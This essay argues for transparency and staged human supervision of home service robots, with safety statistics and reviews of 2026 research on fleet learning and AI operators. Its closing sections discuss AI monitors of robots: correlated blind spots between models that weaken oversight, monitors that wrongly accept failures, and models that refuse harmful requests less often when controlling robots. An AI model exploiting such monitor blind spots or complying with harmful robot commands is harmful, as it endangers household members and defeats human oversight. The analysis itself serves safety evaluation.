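The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argued that lawmakers and the public need to know how often remote staff help driverless cars. All seven companies it questioned refused to disclose this. The office found Tesla's refusal especially concerning because Tesla's remote staff can drive the cars themselves. Companies could fairly object to publishing only the rate, since one with vigilant staff could look worse than one whose staff miss problems, so they should publish more information alongside it. Public information about home robots is no better. humanoid.guide's *Tau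 Robotics offers humanoid home cleaning at $30 an hour* notes that the broadcast report it summarizes gave no fleet numbers or measures of autonomy.

For each task and software version, a home service should publish:

- the hours the robots spent under each mode of control
- interventions per 100 hours, with stalled chores separate from risks to people
- the share of staged faults that operators caught, and their slowest responses
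- the share of help requests that waited longer than the robot could safely wait
- injuries, damage and unplanned contact with people, including cases where an onboard protection prevented harm
- the number of robots per operator in the busiest hour

Customers can't reliably tell by watching whether a person is controlling a robot. *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (Nakajima, 2026) reports an experiment in which 9,341 people in six countries each watched 12 short robot videos. When the videos had no label, participants judched correctly whether a person was controlling the robot 52.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. They were right about 64.7% of the teleoperated videos but only 44.6% of the others, so they seem to have suspected a hidden operator fairly often whether or not there was one.

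Other participants saw each video with a label stating whether it contained teleoperation and explaining the visible clues. Their accuracy was only 2.9 percentage points higher, even though the labels gave participants the answer, which suggests that many people ignored them. The labels also slightly reduced how often people overestimated the robots' abilities, but this effect disappeared when the labels were removed. All the real footage came from the institute where Nakajima worked. This made it possible to know which robots had an operator, but it limits how far the result applies to companies' advertisements.

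Nakajima proposes a permanent label in the corner of the picture or a statement in the first line of the caption. For a home service, a label that switches between "operator steering" and "robot moving by itself" would be more informative than a single label for the whole video, because one visit can include both.

### How many harm-free hours are enough

If each visit has a probability p of causing serious harm, the chance that n visits all pass without any is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer for large n is

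upper limit ≈ 3/n

Newsroom America reported a couple of hundred cleanings for Tau. Even if none of them caused serious harm, that would rule out only rates of serious harm above about 1.5%, or one visit in 67. To show that a robot causes less than one serious harm per 10,000 hours, a company needs about 30,000 hours without any. If one occurs during that time, the company needs about 47,000 hours in total.

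One serious harm per 10,000 hours of operation is a lenient target. A robot that works two hours a day would take just under 14 years to reach 10,000 hours, which may sound acceptable to one family. At that rate, ten thousand such robots would seriously harm someone about 730 times a year.

The formula holds only if future visits resemble past ones, and a software update can change how the robot behaves. Under a new policy, the robot may hold knives differently or take another route past the sofa, so hours from the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one. A company that completes 1,000 hours a week and updates the policy every two weeks collects 2,000 hours on each version, which is enough to rule out only rates above 15 per 10,000 hours. It can keep some of the older evidence relevant by leaving the speed limits, force limits and stop routines unchanged when it updates the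 policy, and by repeating the staged faults after each update.

Harm-free hours with an operator watching are also weak evidence of what would happen without one. The company has to review each intervention, judge what would have happened otherwise, and count the harms that operators prevented. If operators prevented six serious injuries in 30,000 harm-free hours, the rate without them would have been around two per 10,000 hours. It would have been higher if the onboard protections had not prevented other injuries.

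### Reducing supervision one task at a time

A robot that vacuums reliably may still be dangerous with a kettle, so a company should decide separately for each task when to reduce supervision. This table gives proposed numbers for a task that could seriously injure someone.

| Stage | Conditions for entering | Grounds for going back |
|---|---|---|
| One operator steers one robot | The onboard protections pass every staged fault | A protection fails: suspend the task |
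| One operator watches one robot | The robot completes 95 of 100 attempts in test homes unaided; operators catch all of 60 staged faults | Operators miss a staged fault that could have injured someone |
| One operator checks several robots in turn | The robot can wait safely at every point in the task; 3,000 hours in which no operator had to prevent a serious harm | Robots wait longer than is safe, or an operator has to prevent a serious harm |
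| The operator answers on request | 30,000 such hours; the failure detector catches all of 60 staged faults | Any serious harm, or a dangerous failure that the robot did not report |

After an update to the robot's policy, every task should go back one stage until the robot has repeated the staged tests. A robot in a new home should have one operator watching it for its first few visits.

Some tasks should not enter the first stage yet. Tau's robots don't handle medication or cash, use ladders, work outdoors or deal with biohazards, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. For tasks where a mistake can only make a mess, such as sorting socks, a few hundred hours would be enough to move between stages.

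Returning a task to closer supervision is harder than it looks because the company needs enough operators who have kept up their steering skills through regular practice. If four people have been answering calls from 32 robots and the task goes back to one operator per robot, 28 robots must stop doing it. A company that isn't prepared to cancel those visits will be tempted to explain away the failure instead of restoring closer supervision.

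### Tau's plan for 2028 or 2029

Tau plans to phase out its technicians around 2028 or 2029 if its robots become more self-sufficient, Koch told CBS News. He also said Tau is not entirely sure of the robot's limits. A self-sufficient robot is not necessarily safe, since it could finish every chore and still knock over a toddler.

Tau could gather enough hours for some common tasks by then. Suppose it reaches its target of 1,000 one-hour cleanings a week at the end of 2027, with two robots on each visit, and vacuuming takes a fifth of their time. The robots would then vacuum for 400 hours a week and reach 30,000 hours in 75 weeks, around the middle of 2029. With one robot per visit, it would take until late 2030. Both dates assume that Tau hardly changes its software in the meantime, which is unlikely because it records every visit to improve the software.

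This method would take too long for rare tasks. If the robots spend 1% of their time on stairs, collecting 30,000 hours of stair-climbing would take nearly 29 years, even with two robots per visit. Tau would need a much larger fleet, very thorough staged tests, or a rule that staff carry the robot upstairs. Phasing out continuous supervision of vacuuming by 2029 is therefore plausible, but removing technicians from every part of a visit by then would mean relying on much less than 30,000 hours of evidence for rare tasks.

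Goldberg, the Berkeley roboticist, estimated shortly after Tau's launch that it would take another decade of research before robots could do such housework effectively. Research on replacing operators has moved quickly since.

### Learning without new corrections

Operators' corrections now serve as training data, but *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a way for robots to improve without new corrections. People label each attempt a success or a failure. When an attempt fails, software takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the end. It then searches other robots' successful attempts for similar moments, and the policy trains more often on what the successful robots did in those moments.

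The team tried this on five tabletop tasks: arranging flowers, folding a T-shirt, charging a phone, assembling a stool and packing a phone box. With the largest fleet for each task, success rates ranged from 93.3% to 99.2% over 120 trials per task on two robots that had not contributed training data. Only phone packing used all 96 robots, while stool assembly used 32 and the other tasks used 16. On average, the robots' success rate was 16.7 percentage points higher than that of six human teleoperators doing the same tasks.

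Human corrections still accounted for most of the improvement. Training on demonstrations alone gave an average success rate of 36.3%, corrections from operators raised it to 81.0%, and the robots' own experience raised it to 97.3%. Training with a fleet of only eight robots made the policy worse at assembling stools and packing phones.

This is strong evidence that a company can eventually stop paying people to demonstrate a repeated task, but much weaker evidence that nobody needs to watch the robot. People still reset the scene after each attempt, which nobody is available to do in a private home, and a success label doesn't record whether the arm came close to someone. Even 120 trials without a serious harm would rule out only serious-harm rates above 2.5% per trial.

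### General AI models in the operator's place

General AI models could take over the operator's other work, such as choosing what to do next and answering the robot's questions. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's Astra model directed a Unitree G1 humanoid in an unfamiliar kitchen. The robot first explored the room and saved images, which Astra used to build a 3D model. Astra then chose among ready-made skills for walking, picking up and placing objects, and opening drawers, and revised its choice when one failed.

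In one demonstration, the robot gathered bags of coffee and threw away spoiled cartons. In another, a person said they had forgotten their medicine, and the robot found it in a drawer and handed it over. These tasks go well beyond vacuuming without help, and the robot needed no training in that kitchen. Handing over medicine should require a second check, however, because a request for "my medicine" doesn't identify the right box. Two demonstrations can show that a model is able to direct such chores, but they are too few to measure how often it would fetch the wrong medicine.

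*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* collects other results that help explain why a model that directs chores well may still be a poor supervisor. When asked questions about a scene that the available observations could not answer, the best model recognized 43% as unanswerable, while people recognized 91%. An AI operator that rarely answers "can't tell" would be dangerous if its picture of a pan froze. In another study, six models refused 72% of harmful requests in text but only 18% when controlling a real robot. Models are also slow. In one real-robot evaluation, tasks took about 100 times as long as a person needed, mostly because of the model's thinking time. Onboard protections would therefore matter at least as much with an AI operator as with a human one.

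### Whether an AI monitor would have the same blind spots

A company could instead let one AI control the robot and another monitor it. Suppose the robot makes a dangerous mistake in one action out of 100. A monitor that misses 10% of those mistakes lets through one dangerous action in every 1,000 actions. If it misses 60% because it misreads the same scenes as the robot, it lets through six in 1,000. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that do digital work, recommends measuring how often the checker accepts the worker's actual errors, which the checker's average accuracy doesn't measure.

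There is good evidence that language models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer or with the same basic design, and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. Both studies used language tasks. Their results make it likely that home robots share blind spots too, but neither study measured this.

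*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 AI models could monitor robots by asking them whether each of 2,197 recorded attempts had succeeded. The best model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failures and on successes) was 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. Models did well when an object visibly moved, but none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks that depended on contact between parts. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to call the attempt a success, and more reasoning did not fix this. In a home, such a monitor might report that a stove is off when the knob hasn't quite clicked into place. A robot control policy that relies on similar cameras could easily make the same mistake. The test did not include Astra or other models from late 2026, which may do better.

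This bias is not universal. The AI judge in *OSCAR* (2026), which was told to accept only fully completed tasks, wrongly accepted about 10% of failures in 100 clips and rejected about a third of the successes. Rejecting successes is safer than accepting failures, but it would produce many false alerts. Training helps on familiar equipment. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports 95.2% balanced accuracy for a model trained to judge robot videos and tested on the same type of robot. On robots and laboratories it had not seen, the model separated successes from failures no better than the untrained model. A company that sells one type of robot could benefit from such training, but the monitor would not have been trained on any customer's kitchen.

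Giving the monitor different evidence is more promising than buying it from a different developer. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a system that combines a statistical check for erratic changes in the robot's planned movements with an AI model that checks the video for lack of progress. Together they detected over 97% of failures of previously unseen kinds, in simulation and on real robots. A home monitor could also use force readings from the gripper, a temperature sensor or a wall camera, though the camera would intrude more on the household's privacy.

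To test whether the AI monitor can replace human operators, the company would run it silently beside them, through the staged faults and several thousand hours of real visits, and compare what each missed. If people keep catching dangerous faults that both the robot and the monitor miss, the task still needs a human operator.
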